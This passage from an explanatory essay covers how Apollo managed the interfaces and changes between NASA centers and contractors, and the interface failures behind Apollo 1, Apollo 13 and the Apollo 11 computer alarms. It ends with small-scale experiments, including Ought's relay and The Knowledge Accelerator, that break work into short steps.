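NASA divided the Space Shuttle, whose systems integration Morris later managed, differently. To recover and reuse the most expensive equipment, it put most of the electronics and the main propulsion components in the winged orbiter and left the propellant in a separate tank. More than ten times as many wires crossed that boundary as had crossed Apollo's, along with major fluid lines, and integration took a larger share of the program's resources. Apollo's boundary could be simple partly because nobody expected to recover the rocket.

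Although the boundary between the spacecraft and the rocket was simple, the spacecraft's designers could make the rocket's second stage harder to build without changing any of the hundred wires. The rocket had to lift whatever the spacecraft weighed, so when the spacecraft grew heavier, the second stage had to become lighter. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974) lists the resulting design changes among the causes of that stage's severe difficulties, along with its size, its materials and the problems of welding and insulating it. One test stage broke apart during a loading test in September 1965, and another exploded in May 1966, injuring several technicians.

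### Writing the boundaries down

NASA divided Apollo's requirements from the top down. The program specification stated what Apollo as a whole had to do, each center's project specifications covered that center's share, and further specifications covered the products that contractors delivered. NASA's *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970) made Headquarters responsible for checking that the projects' requirements agreed with the program's, and the centers responsible for the level below.

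The manual's basic unit was the "contract end item", a product that the government would inspect and formally accept. It was normally the smallest assembly for which NASA managed the contractor directly. Each item therefore resembled a bounded task, with a stated goal and a definite end, and the contractor decided how to organize the work within it.

NASA used interface control documents for the boundaries between centers. *Apollo Inter-Center ICD Management Procedure* (1969) defines the four kinds of interface they covered. Physical interfaces concern whether parts fit together and leave room for access. Functional interfaces include structural loads, fluid flows and electrical signals. Environmental interfaces cover what one part imposes on another, such as heat, vibration or electrical interference. Operational interfaces cover the order in which people assemble, test and use the parts.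 Once the centers had agreed on a document, none of them could change it alone. The documents left out anything that was one center's sole responsibility, so a center could redesign the inside of its part as long as the boundary stayed the same.

From 1963 the centers kept these documents in a repository in Huntsville, which came to hold hundreds, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Some covered boundaries between centers, such as the one between Houston's command module and the tower from which Kennedy's staff serviced it. Others covered boundaries within a center, such as the one between the rocket's third stage and the ring of guidance equipment above it.

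Groves's engineers had split up blueprints to hide the whole. An interface control document had the opposite purpose of giving each side the facts it needed about the other. Anyone outside the normal distribution lists could ask for a copy, but officials had to rule on doubtful cases of "need-to-know", a term that survived from the wartime project.

The documents could record only what the engineers had already decided. Kennedy had to design its control rooms while Houston was still designing the spacecraft. In October 1962 Houston asked for space for one six-meter console. By early 1963 it wanted two such consoles and 35 equipment racks, and a year later it was still unsure what it needed. Some people at Kennedy suspected that their colleagues in Houston were not being fully open. American Spacecraft attributes the delays mainly to the unfinished design and a shortage of experienced staff,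 but adds that all three centers, despite their public goal, were reluctant to share information that might reduce their authority.

### One change from request to approval

Low assumed that any change was undesirable, because it undid the value of earlier tests and could have effects far beyond those the first analysis found. But NASA was designing, testing and flying Apollo at the same time, so it could not avoid changes. It had to make sure nobody made one without finding out who else it affected.

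Suppose an engineer in Houston wanted the rocket to hold an emergency signal slightly longer on one of the hundred wires. Under NASA's interface procedure, anyone could propose such a change, but a panel with members from the affected centers had to decide whether it was necessary. If it was, the panel wrote an interface revision notice, and its leading members from each center signed it.

The notice then goes to the Apollo program offices in Houston and Huntsville, because each center is responsible for one end of the wire. Within fifteen working days, each office must assess the effects on its program and get a decision from its configuration control board. At Kennedy, according to Apollo Explorer, the board would circulate a "request for impact", asking whether the change would harm any other work, what it would cost and when the staff would need it. A board can approve the notice, reject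 it, postpone a decision or return it to the panel with instructions. It cannot rewrite the notice, so the two boards cannot approve different versions.

If both boards approve the notice, each issues a numbered directive, and both numbers go on the master copy. The repository in Huntsville then logs the notice and sends out copies. If both boards reject it, the repository keeps a copy marked "Disapproved." If they disagree, the notice goes to the top board at Headquarters. The engineer in Houston cannot settle the disagreement by changing Houston's end of the wire. A document could have at most six approved notices outstanding, so nobody had to work out the current agreement from a long series of amendments.

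A project board at Marshall could decide on a change that affected only one stage of the rocket. The top board had to approve any change that affected the program's specification, the launch date or a large enough contract.

By 1968 the centers had a worrying backlog of interface documents awaiting final approval. Boeing investigated Kennedy Space Center's part of the system that May and found that the documents contained irrelevant material and that the complicated procedure wasted time. Kennedy spent six months overhauling the system and closed every open document before the first crewed Apollo flight in October.

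According to Low's account in NASA's collection, the board that controlled changes to the spacecraft met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969, or about every eight days. It considered 1,697 changes, about 19 per meeting, approving 1,341 and rejecting 356. Low explains that earlier reviews let through only changes considered mandatory for flight safety, so the board rejected about one in five changes that other people had already judged essential. Low does not say how many proposals the earlier reviews stopped, so the figures do not show how strict the whole system was.

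Low chaired the board and made the final decision. Its members included the heads of Houston's main technical groups and the contractors' program managers. They examined a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen in the same technical detail as the new hatch that followed the Apollo 1 fire. Low found the board most valuable as a forum where the people who built the spacecraft made decisions together with those who would use it. Looking back, he would have changed few, if any, of its decisions, though he was judging his own work.

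Eberhard Rees, who became Marshall's director in 1970, was more guarded about configuration control. He called it "extremely fruitful" for a program as expensive as Apollo, where failure would have had dire consequences, but warned that the same thoroughness could be prohibitively expensive for a program with less money.

### Who would do the integrating

NASA took longer to decide who would settle disputes between its centers. It first looked outside for help, and in February 1962 it signed a contract with General Electric that eventually came to more than $615 million. The company was to develop equipment for checking out the rocket and spacecraft, assess their reliability, and make sure that signals, fluids and mechanical parts matched where equipment from different places connected. James Webb, NASA's administrator, also asked the president of AT&T, the telephone company, to form a group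 of systems engineers to help Headquarters make technical decisions. The new company, Bellcomm, began work that March, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

The centers resisted General Electric almost at once. Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer who directed Marshall, and his counterpart in Florida thought the company would take over their responsibilities. The firms building the rocket's stages did not want a competitor supervising them. In August 1962 officials from all three centers met to define the company's tasks so as to "minimize GE's overall integration role". General Electric's managers joined the meeting the next day and were dismayed to learn what the centers had left them. A House subcommittee looked into the contract in 1963, and that August NASA gave in to the centers. General Electric kept the checkout and reliability work and became a consultant and data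 processor, but it would not manage the development of the space vehicle.

Something similar happened to Bellcomm, though less publicly. Morris recounts that for part of the program, Headquarters kept the integration work and had Bellcomm lead it. NASA eventually gave this up, partly because it took responsibility away from the center directors and set the centers against the program director. Bellcomm still appears in Bilstein's organization chart as the systems engineering office at Headquarters, but the centers got the integration work back. Outsiders could study an interface, but the engineers who understood the hardware on each side, and could change it, worked for the centers and their contractors.

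Those engineers met on panels with members from different centers. Von Braun called the panels "the only effective medium of working out technical problems in detail" across center lines. By 1963 there were seven panels and ten other coordinating groups, and Robert Gilruth, the director in Houston, complained about the number of meetings. When a panel could not agree, the three center directors had to decide. Von Braun thought they sometimes missed the best solution because they were seeking a compromise, so he invited Headquarters to take part. Headquarters directed the resulting Panel Review Board, which first met in August 1963 and abolished two of the groups.

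George Mueller took over the Office of Manned Space Flight at Headquarters the following month. He thought the centers were too independent and talked to Headquarters too little, so he set up the same five offices in Washington and at each center, for program control, systems engineering, testing, reliability and quality, and flight operations. A test specialist at Marshall could then talk every day to a counterpart in Washington, while formal orders still went through the center's director. Staff called the offices "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials. Mueller recalled in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that the major contractors set up matching offices too.

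Under Mueller, the Air Force general Samuel Phillips directed the Apollo Program Office. American Spacecraft describes the office as having centralized authority over everything from design and purchasing to testing and training. Groves had also run the Manhattan Project from a central office in Washington, but he kept most of what he knew from the workforce. Mueller took the contractors' chief executives to meetings at one another's plants and the NASA centers, where they heard what everyone else was doing. He later said that Apollo could not have succeeded without these meetings.

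### Methods from the missile programs

Much of this system came from the Air Force, which had also had to fit together many contractors' work when it built long-range missiles. Phillips had run the Minuteman missile program, and Mueller had worked for a contractor on the missile programs. According to Landis in *50 years after the Eagle landed*, Apollo was behind schedule and over budget when NASA asked for Phillips by name. Lichtgarn recounts in *The Secret of Apollo* that Mueller brought in dozens of other managers from the Air Force. The configuration manual that Phillips issued in May 1964 followed Air Force procedures, though Bilstein describes NASA's version as simpler. Mueller called his five matching offices a "fallout from the ballistic missile program".

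The space historian Stephen Johnson argues that these methods were necessary for success. Engineers had developed change control, configuration management and strict testing while investigating technical problems in the missile programs, according to NASA's (2013) summary of his book, *The Secret of Apollo*. As a contrast, Johnson uses ELDO, a European consortium that adopted the American methods only haphazardly and whose rocket failed again in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. But ELDO also lacked authority over the work, so it is unclear from this comparison how much good procedures mattered and how much it mattered to have someone who could enforce them.

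The dates also limit how much we can credit to the new manual. Kennedy Space Center had trouble fitting it to a program already under way and did not announce plans to adopt it until September 1965. By then the first of the panels had existed for almost four years, and the designers had long since chosen the main parts of the rocket and spacecraft.

### Reviews and the power to stop

The manual set out a series of reviews. Engineers examined the proposed design at a preliminary design review and the detailed design at a critical design review. At a "first article configuration inspection", they checked the first item built to the settled design against its drawings. This inspection could prove only that the contractor had built what NASA had approved, not that the item worked. Next came a design certification review of whether the hardware, as built, would work as part of the whole system.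 A flight readiness review followed shortly before launch.

After liftoff, several people had the power to stop a flight. An Air Force safety officer could shut down the engines and blow open the propellant tanks if the rocket strayed toward a populated area. Officials at the Kennedy Space Center wanted their launch director to have the power to abort the flight in the first ten seconds, before the rocket cleared the tower. The astronauts objected that he might do so at a bad moment for them or the spacecraft. They won, so the director could only switch on a warning light in the cabin, and the crew would decide whether to fire the escape system.

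### Testing the parts and then the whole

Low thought that the depth and breadth of testing did more than anything else to make the spacecraft reliable. Engineers tested prototypes for design faults, then tested every flight item for manufacturing faults. Among components that were otherwise ready to install, 5 percent failed vibration tests and 10.3 percent failed tests of heat and cold. A prototype could also pass by luck, and some design faults showed up only after engineers had tested many copies of the same component.

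The next steps were to test the wiring of the assembled spacecraft, then each subsystem, then groups of systems, and finally the complete spacecraft with everything running. At the launch site, a crew operated each spacecraft in a chamber that reproduced the low pressure at high altitude.

Von Braun's engineers gave each part of the rocket a reliability figure, such as 0.9999998, and multiplied the figures together. The product had to stay above 0.99. If every part had a reliability of 0.9999998 and the rocket needed all of them, about 50,000 parts would bring the product down to 0.99. The method shows why parts of ordinary quality were not good enough, but it counts only failures of parts, so crossed wires between two perfect parts would not change the result.

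Only a flight could test everything together. Rocket engineers had traditionally begun by flying a live first stage with dead weight on top, adding a live second stage only after the first had flown successfully. If a flight failed, few new parts could be the cause. Mueller abandoned this approach in a memo of October 31, 1963, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*. He wanted "all-up" flights, so the first Saturn V would fly with all three stages live and a complete spacecraft on top. The Minuteman program had used the method first.

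Von Braun recalled in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that the idea "sounded reckless" but that Mueller's reasoning was impeccable. Water takes up much less room than the same weight of liquid hydrogen, so a rocket with water in place of its upper stages would be much shorter than the real one. It would bend differently and have different aerodynamics, so the test would partly be of a different rocket. The engineers could avoid this by filling full-sized dummy stages with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it. But the Los Angeles Times (2015) quotes Ernst Stuhlinger, another member of von Braun's team, as recalling that Mueller had won them over "not with a technical argument but with a psychological argument".

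All-up testing made many flights unnecessary. Under the earlier plan, at least ten Saturn Vs would have flown without a crew, and perhaps the seventeenth would have made the first landing. Instead, the third carried a crew around the Moon and the sixth carried the crew that landed. Von Braun, who had doubted the idea at first, concluded that without all-up testing the landing could not have come as early as 1969.

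The first Saturn V flew without a crew as Apollo 4 on November 9, 1967. According to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*, NASA had arranged to take 4,098 measurements during the flight. These would help engineers trace a fault even with so many new parts flying at once. The flight was almost perfect, but the next one, Apollo 6, had major failures. Low blamed defects in the propulsion system and in the section joining the rocket to the spacecraft that had not been apparent on Apollo 4. Bilstein adds that engineers had cross-wired engines on the second stage, which lost two of its five engines.

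A defect that causes trouble on half of all flights has an even chance of not showing up on one test flight and a one-in-four chance of not showing up on two. Mueller's memo had called for two successful flights before a crew flew, and Apollo 6 hardly counted as a success. After extensive ground tests and hardware changes, NASA nevertheless put a crew on the third Saturn V and sent them around the Moon on Apollo 8 in December 1968.

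Once flights carried crews, NASA went back to adding a limited number of new things on each one. Apollo 9 was the first to fly the lunar module and the command module together. Engineers also had to explain every failure before the next flight, usually within about six weeks. The five flights from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 had 116 anomalies, by Low's count.

On Apollo 10 the normally steady temperature of a fuel cell began to swing up and down and set off an alarm. The swings did no harm, but nobody knew whether the next ones would be larger. Engineers from NASA and two contractors spent weeks finding out why the temperature swung, whereas Nichols had praised the calutron operators for not asking why a needle moved. The engineers found that a small disturbance could start the swings when the cell was cool and supplying a lot of power, and that the swings would never grow beyond a certain size.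 They left the fuel cell as it was and worked out procedures for stopping the swings if they happened again.

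## Apollo failures between parts

The temperature swings on Apollo 10 came from a single component, which engineers could study until they understood it. The fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew, the explosion on Apollo 13 and the computer alarms during the Apollo 11 landing were harder to foresee. Each came from a combination of things that different people had designed, approved or operated, and most of those people had followed their instructions.

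### A test that nobody classed as hazardous

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee lay in a command module on top of an unfueled rocket in Florida. They were rehearsing a countdown with the spacecraft on its own power, which NASA called a "plugs out" test. At 6:31 p.m. Chaffee reported a fire in the cabin. All three men died before anyone could reach them.

The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, about two pounds above the pressure outside. Ordinary air is only a fifth oxygen, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of outside air. In space the cabin pressure would have been about five pounds, so the fire risk was greater in the rehearsal than in the flight.

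Many kinds of flammable material surrounded the crew, some of it close to possible spark sources. NASA set up the Apollo 204 Review Board after the fire, and the board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists faults in the design, manufacture, installation and quality control of the wiring. The coolant, which often leaked at soldered joints, could also burn.

The inner hatch opened into the cabin, so pressure inside held it shut. Even before the fire, the pressure inside was two pounds per square inch higher than outside, which put 288 pounds of force on each square foot of the hatch. The fire then raised the pressure until the cabin burst. The board concluded that the crew could never have escaped, because they could not open the hatch before the rupture and lost consciousness soon after it.

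NASA's safety office at Kennedy Space Center had to approve any operation classed as hazardous, such as loading propellant or handling explosives. It had reviewed the plugs-out procedure for an earlier spacecraft, number 009, and classed it as not hazardous. The contractor had to resubmit the procedure only if a change made it hazardous, and it did not submit the version for Apollo 1. But 009 had carried no crew. According to NASA's review history of the Apollo 1 spacecraft, it was the first of only two craft in that first series meant for astronauts. Putting three men in the cabin was the change that should have prompted a new review.

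That classification also removed several safeguards. NASA's published panel reports show that only one of the firemen who reached the spacecraft had trained on its hatches, because their managers expected a specialist rescue team to be present for hazardous tests. That team was waiting at the fire station for an escape drill at the end of the test. The manual for emergency escapes covered only the last 30 minutes of a countdown. It allowed the crew 60 seconds to open the hatches and get out after venting the cabin, but no crew in spacesuits had ever practiced the whole sequence with flight hatches. Rescuers needed up to five minutes and 27 seconds to open the inner hatch from outside. Better preparation might not have saved the crew, because they lost consciousness so quickly, but it would have given someone a reason to time an escape through that hatch.

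The spacecraft program office in Houston was formally responsible for guarding against fire. The management appendix to the Apollo 204 Review Board's report assigns it "all crew safety requirements" and the job of judging whether the procedures for each major ground test were adequate. But North American Aviation, which built the command module, also prepared the test procedure, and Kennedy ran the test, so each organization could assume that another had considered the danger of fire. Their rules on flammable materials also differed.

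A Senate committee found no adequate explanation for the oversight, according to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968). The only explanation it heard was that a fire needs oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition, and that NASA officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. The logic was sound, but it required near-perfect wiring. If a cabin had a thousand places where a wire might spark, each with a one in ten thousand chance of doing so during a test, the chance of at least one spark would be almost 10 percent. The committee blamed overconfidence after years of successful tests in pure oxygen. According to Apollo Explorer, Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that crews had the right to refuse to enter an unsafe spacecraft, but that none of them had seriously considered a fire.

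The board never established what started the fire. It thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor on the left side, where power wiring ran past the oxygen equipment. A North American director suggested that Grissom had accidentally scuffed a wire, but Borman testified that the board had found no evidence of this. A test fire in a full-scale mock-up closely reproduced the way the fire spread. All the board's members were government employees, most of them from NASA, which drew criticism from Congress, but the board faulted NASA's management as well as the contractor's workmanship.

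NASA then replaced the hatch with one that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material, and filled the cabin on the launch pad with 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen. The board had asked only for further study of a second gas, because monitoring and controlling a mixture would bring its own risks. Engineers also reexamined the high-pressure oxygen system in the service module but failed to recognize that its tanks were dangerous too.

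### An oxygen tank and a change of voltage

On April 13, 1970, one of those tanks failed on the way to the Moon. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, often called the Cortright report after the board's chairman, traces the accident to a 1965 change in the specification for the tanks' heaters. Each tank contained a heater to maintain pressure, fans to stir the oxygen, and two thermostatic switches to cut off the heater at about 80 degrees Fahrenheit. In 1962 North American had told Beech Aircraft, which made the tanks, to design the heaters for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. Its 1965 specification called for 65 volts when technicians pressurized the tanks on the ground. A heater's power rises with the square of the voltage, so 65 volts would heat the oxygen more than five times as fast.

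Beech received the new specification but did not pass it on to its switch supplier or ask for the switches to be changed. The switches were rated for 30 volts. They could carry the current at 65 volts as long as they stayed closed, and the cold oxygen in a well-filled tank always kept them closed. If they began to open at 65 volts, an arc would weld the contacts together.

The fault might have stayed harmless without an unrelated mishap. In 1968 workers at North American left one bolt in place when they tried to lift the shelf that held the tank. The lifting fixture broke, and the shelf dropped about five centimeters, according to Apollo Explorer. The drop probably displaced a loose tube used to fill and empty the tank. North American retested the shelf without putting cold oxygen in the tank, then installed the shelf in the spacecraft that became Apollo 13.

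In March 1970, after a practice countdown, the launch crew could not empty the tank the usual way, by pushing the liquid out with warm gas. They boiled it off instead, leaving the heaters on for about eight hours while they repeatedly raised and released the pressure. The switches probably welded shut when the tank grew warm enough for them to open. Later tests showed that parts of the heater assembly could have reached about 1,000 degrees, hot enough to crack or destroy the Teflon insulation on nearby fan wires.

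The Apollo 13 Review Board found that the launch crew contacted the appropriate people before changing the procedure and made the change through the proper system. The crew also kept the heaters within the specified voltage and current, but the specification did not limit how long the heaters could run. The crew assumed the switches would protect the tank.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
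| Document reviews by Beech, North American and NASA | Nobody compared the switch's rating with the ground supply. |
| Qualification and acceptance tests | The only test of the switches' opening took place in an oven, without the heater's current. |
| Review of oxygen systems after Apollo 1 | The reviewers did not recognize the tank's deficiencies. |
| Retest after the shelf dropped | It concentrated on the wiring and did not reveal the displaced tube. |
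| Emptying the tank at Kennedy | Nobody noticed that the temperature had gone off the scale, or checked the ammeters, which would have shown whether the switches opened. |
| Review of the emptying procedure before flight | Many of the officials did not know how long the heaters had been on. |
| Final countdown | The only irregularity in the tank was a small leak at a vent connection, which the crew fixed. |

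Officials at Houston, Kennedy, North American and Beech discussed the tank by telephone and gave one another some incomplete or wrong information. Nobody told the project officials handling the emptying problem that the shelf had been dropped. The board wrote that officials would have replaced the tank if they had known it had been heated for a long time with failed switches.

Almost 56 hours into the flight, Mission Control asked the crew to switch on the fans. A short circuit occurred three seconds after the fans in the damaged tank came on, and the tank failed about a minute and a half later. The rising pressure should have triggered the cabin's main alarm. But a minor warning about low hydrogen pressure was already active, and the alarm's designers had made one warning block any others from the same group of tanks. The board judged that an alarm could not have saved the tank but would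 have helped people work out what was happening. The crew survived by using the lunar module as a lifeboat.

The board could not examine the tank, so it based this explanation on radio data, the crew's observations and tests of similar equipment. Some details remained uncertain, but the board was confident about the switches because it had seen identical ones weld shut. It called the missing test of the switches "a serious oversight in which all parties shared." It also found that everyone had apparently followed the management controls in force when the oxygen system was designed. NASA had since made its controls and reviews more detailed but still did not catch the old switch.

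### Two power supplies out of step

On July 20, 1969, as Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended toward the Moon, their computer displayed "1202", an alarm neither of them recognized. It meant the computer had more work than it could finish. In *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004), Don Eyles, who helped write the landing software at the MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, traces the overload to the specification of two electrical supplies.

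MIT's guidance system had one of these supplies, and a control unit from Grumman, which built the lunar module, had the other. Both alternated 800 times a second. Years earlier, the engineers had written in the interface control document that the two must be "frequency locked", meaning they alternated at the same rate, but had not required them to be in phase, meaning they peaked at the same moment. The supplies kept a constant offset, but its size depended on the exact moment someone switched on the computer.

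The offset mattered because of the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need to find the command module if they had to abandon the landing. With the radar's mode switch in the position the checklist called for, the sensors on its antenna ran on Grumman's supply, while the circuits that read them used MIT's supply as a reference. If the supplies were about a quarter of a cycle apart, the signals did not correspond to any possible antenna angle. The circuits then kept correcting their reading up or down, as fast as 6,400 times a second for each of the antenna's two angles. Each correction took the computer 11.7 millionths of a second. The computer therefore lost up to

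2 × 6,400 × 0.0000117 = 0.15

of its time, or 15 percent. Eyles and his colleagues used 13 percent, which matched the behavior they had observed.

The main landing program started every two seconds. Once Aldrin called up an extra display of radar data, the computer had only about 10 percent of its time to spare, or 0.2 seconds per cycle. A 13 percent loss of computer time took 0.26 seconds, so the program was still running when the next copy of it started. Each unfinished copy occupied some working memory, and when the memory ran out, the computer issued an alarm and restarted its software.

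The restart was possible because, about a year before the flight, managers had asked for software that could survive switching the computer off and on during a landing. The programmers added waypoints from which each important calculation could resume. To add one to a stored number, for instance, the program saved the new value separately, registered a waypoint, and then copied the new value into place. If the computer restarted during the copying, the program would copy the same value again, whereas without the waypoint it might add one twice.

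After each restart, the computer resumed only the latest copy of the landing program and discarded the older ones. It also dropped Aldrin's display, which the programmers had not protected because it was not essential. Early in the descent, this reduced the load enough to stop the alarms temporarily. Later, the essential calculations alone left less than 10 percent to spare, so restarts cleared the backlog but not its cause, and three alarms came within 40 seconds. They stopped when Armstrong took partial manual control, which gave the computer less to do.

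Fred Martin, one of the MIT laboratory's managers at the time, credits the landing to the way the computer set priorities (*Apollo 11*, 1994). He explains that it ran urgent jobs first and let minor ones, such as refreshing a display, fall behind. He is partly right, because the alternative was to give each job a fixed slot of time, and Eyles thinks such a system would have collapsed as soon as one job overran. But by Eyles's account, the landing program itself had the lowest priority because it was so long. Priority kept the short, urgent jobs on time, and the waypoints prevented the landing program from being lost.

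Flight controllers in Houston told the crew to continue after each alarm. They had recently reviewed the computer's alarms and decided that a 1202 was acceptable unless it came too often or the lander left its path. Nobody knew the cause at the time. Allan Klumpp, who designed the landing guidance, found a danger that the alarms would not have revealed, which he describes in *Apollo 11 Ignores Descent Guidance Faults, Lands Anyway* (2019). If the drain on the computer came and went, the computer could finish old steering commands late and send them in reverse order. In his simulations, these commands could put the lander on a crash course without setting off an alarm. Russ Larson, an MIT engineer in Houston, had given a thumbs-up because his displays looked normal. Klumpp told him 25 years later that they would have looked normal on a crash course too, until it was too late.

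Klumpp blames the checklist for telling the crew to turn on the radar. Eyles replies that the setting should have been harmless and that the fault was in the interface document. NASA acted on both explanations, changing the checklist for later flights and adding software that reset the radar counters if the switch was in the wrong position.

### What could have caught the faults

Better paperwork would have helped Apollo 13 most. Engineers had already written down the two conflicting numbers, 30 volts and 65 volts, and someone only had to compare them. With a list of every part on the heater circuit and its rating, a clerk or an AI agent could have done this without knowing how an oxygen tank works. A record that Beech had received the new specification would not have been enough, because the switches came from another company.

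The missing requirement about phase would have been harder to find by reading, because MIT and Grumman shared one document and their equipment met it. NASA Office of Logic Design's *Lunar Module Interface Control Drawings* describes another such document, for the signals between the computer and the rest of the lander. It defined each signal's name, connector pins, electrical characteristics, circuitry and function, but even a list this thorough depends on someone knowing which characteristics will matter.

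Engineers found the phase problem during testing at the launch site, while preparing the first lunar module, which flew without a crew in January 1968. They documented it, but nobody corrected it. George Silver, an MIT engineer who had been there, heard the Apollo 11 alarms on television and remembered the problem. His explanation reached Houston less than an hour before the crew was due to leave the Moon. The astronauts and their instructors had not encountered the problem in training because, as Martin later learned, the radar switch in the training equipment was not connected to a real computer.

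*System integration issues in Apollo 11* (Blair-Smith, 2011) treats this as a communication problem. An interface document covers only what one system's designers need to know about another system, so it had no obvious place for a warning that a certain switch position could overload the computer. The people who wrote the crew's checklist needed that warning but were not a party to the document.

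A single successful test would also have proved little about phase, since the offset changed each time someone turned on the computer. The heater switch was much easier to test. Trying once to open it at 65 volts with the heater running would have ruined the switch but shown the fault.

Apollo 1 needed a different kind of test, because the oxygen, the hatch and the flammable materials were all part of the planned design. Engineers could have burned a mock-up before the accident, as they did afterward, but only if someone had first recognized that the combination was dangerous. Segrè had noticed such a danger at Oak Ridge when he saw uranium dissolved in water. More detailed specifications for each part would not have led anyone to see the danger in Apollo 1, but a rule requiring a new safety review whenever people entered a spacecraft might have.

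Spare capacity protected Apollo 11 before anyone understood what was wrong. Eyles writes that the programmers had kept some computing time in reserve in case an unknown source used some up, much as DuPont's engineers had added extra tubes at Hanford. Apollo 13 carried a second oxygen tank for safety, but it was so close to the first that the first tank's explosion made it leak. The lunar module was a better reserve because it had its own supplies and engines. The Apollo 1 crew had no reserve that could have given them time to get out of the cabin.

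Another error on Apollo 11 shows how risky it can be to rely on documents alone. The interface document for the landing engine gave a delay of 0.3 seconds between a throttle command and the engine's response. The builders had since improved the engine, and the true delay was about 0.075 seconds, but nobody updated the document. The throttle software worked well in simulators at MIT, Houston, Kennedy and Grumman, but these matching results did not show that the documented delay was right. Several AI agents checking one another's work against the same outdated specification would be no better protected against this kind of error.

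Eyles programmed the software to compensate for only 0.2 seconds of delay because that was enough to stop the thrust from oscillating in his simulations. Klumpp knew that compensating for the full 0.3 seconds would be better in theory, but he let the decision stand because he wanted Eyles, a new colleague, to learn self-reliance. After Apollo 12, a Grumman engineer noticed that the throttle had swung by about 25 percent on both landings, and the search for a cause revealed that the delay figure was wrong. Klumpp's analysis showed that compensating for the full 0.3 seconds would have made the engine surge between minimum and maximum thrust. He thinks the crew would probably have had to abandon the landing, and Eyles thinks they certainly would. Because this theory credits Eyles's own deviation with saving the mission, he has invited someone with no personal stake to check the mathematics.

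## Experiments with workers who each see one short step

Nobody can rerun the Manhattan Project or Apollo with smaller tasks or better-informed workers, so researchers have tested the idea on a small scale. They give each person a few minutes' work, or each AI model a single move, and see whether the pieces combine into a working whole. The results have varied widely, mostly depending on what each worker received from the one before and whether anyone could catch a mistake in it.

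### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why stable pieces help. Citizendium's *Parable of the two watchmakers* retells it. Each man made watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers kept telephoning them. Whenever Tempus put down an unfinished watch, it fell apart. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts each, joined ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he stopped to answer the phone, he lost only the piece he was working on.

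Simon supposed a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each part. In the passage that Hapgood's *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes, he estimated that Tempus would take "about four thousand times as long" as Hora. The true factor is about 2,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an MIT course, calculates it directly. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, adding one part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have all the earlier parts in place. The expected number of steps to assemble *k* parts is therefore

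*S*ₖ = *T* × (1 + *S*ₖ₋₁) = (*T*ᵏ − 1) / *p*

For Tempus, with *k* = 1,000, this comes to 2,316,257 steps. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each group of ten and has 111 groups to make, or 1,174 steps, so Tempus needs 1,973 times as many. Simon counted only the five steps Hora loses in an average interruption. About nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and including the ten steps each of these takes nearly halves Tempus's disadvantage.

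Hora began with a design that divided neatly into tens. Saltzer warns that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of plausible but wrong ones. A watchmaker also knows at once that he has lost his work when the telephone rings, whereas a worker who makes a mistake may pass it on without noticing.

### Ten minutes on a programming problem

Both difficulties appeared in an experiment that Ought, a research organization, ran from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led the experiment, with help from Owain Evans. They were exploring "factored cognition", the hypothesis that people can solve complex problems by dividing them into smaller ones that someone can solve without knowing the wider context.

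The 103 volunteers were programmers who each worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. They then handed their notes and code editor to someone who had not seen the work. A relay ended when a player found the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem, while the organizers thought a player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. The result is less poor than it looks, because only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, so many of the others received less than an hour's work. The rule for success was also strict. One problem counted as unsolved because the players' answer differed from the correct one by 0.00000001.

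The longest chain had 41 players, who worked ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was hardly long enough to understand either.

One participant remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading such a document sometimes took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a programmer could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Some players began labeling their notes so that later players would know what to skip, and others used their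 turns to tidy the document.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working. They had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone, and they thought players might improve with practice. Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame.

The players were allowed to see the problem but had too little time to take it in. They also had to invent tasks for one another while trying to solve it, whereas the punch-card operators at Los Alamos received operations that physicists had already worked out.

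### Articles that no writer saw whole

A computer can do some of the work of organizing the pieces. In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Hahn, Chang and colleagues had people research and write articles that none of them saw whole. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor marketplace, and earned $1 for five to ten minutes' work. They collected information from the web, and a machine-learning program sorted it into topics, built an outline and gave out new assignments based on what the workers had found.

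Spice (2016) reports in *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* that the researchers tried the system on 11 questions, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. An article cost about $100. If nearly all of that went on $1 tasks, each article took between 8 and 17 hours of labor. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages, including the top five Google results. Travel was an exception. Aniket Kittur, one of the researchers, thought this was probably because travel is such a big business online.

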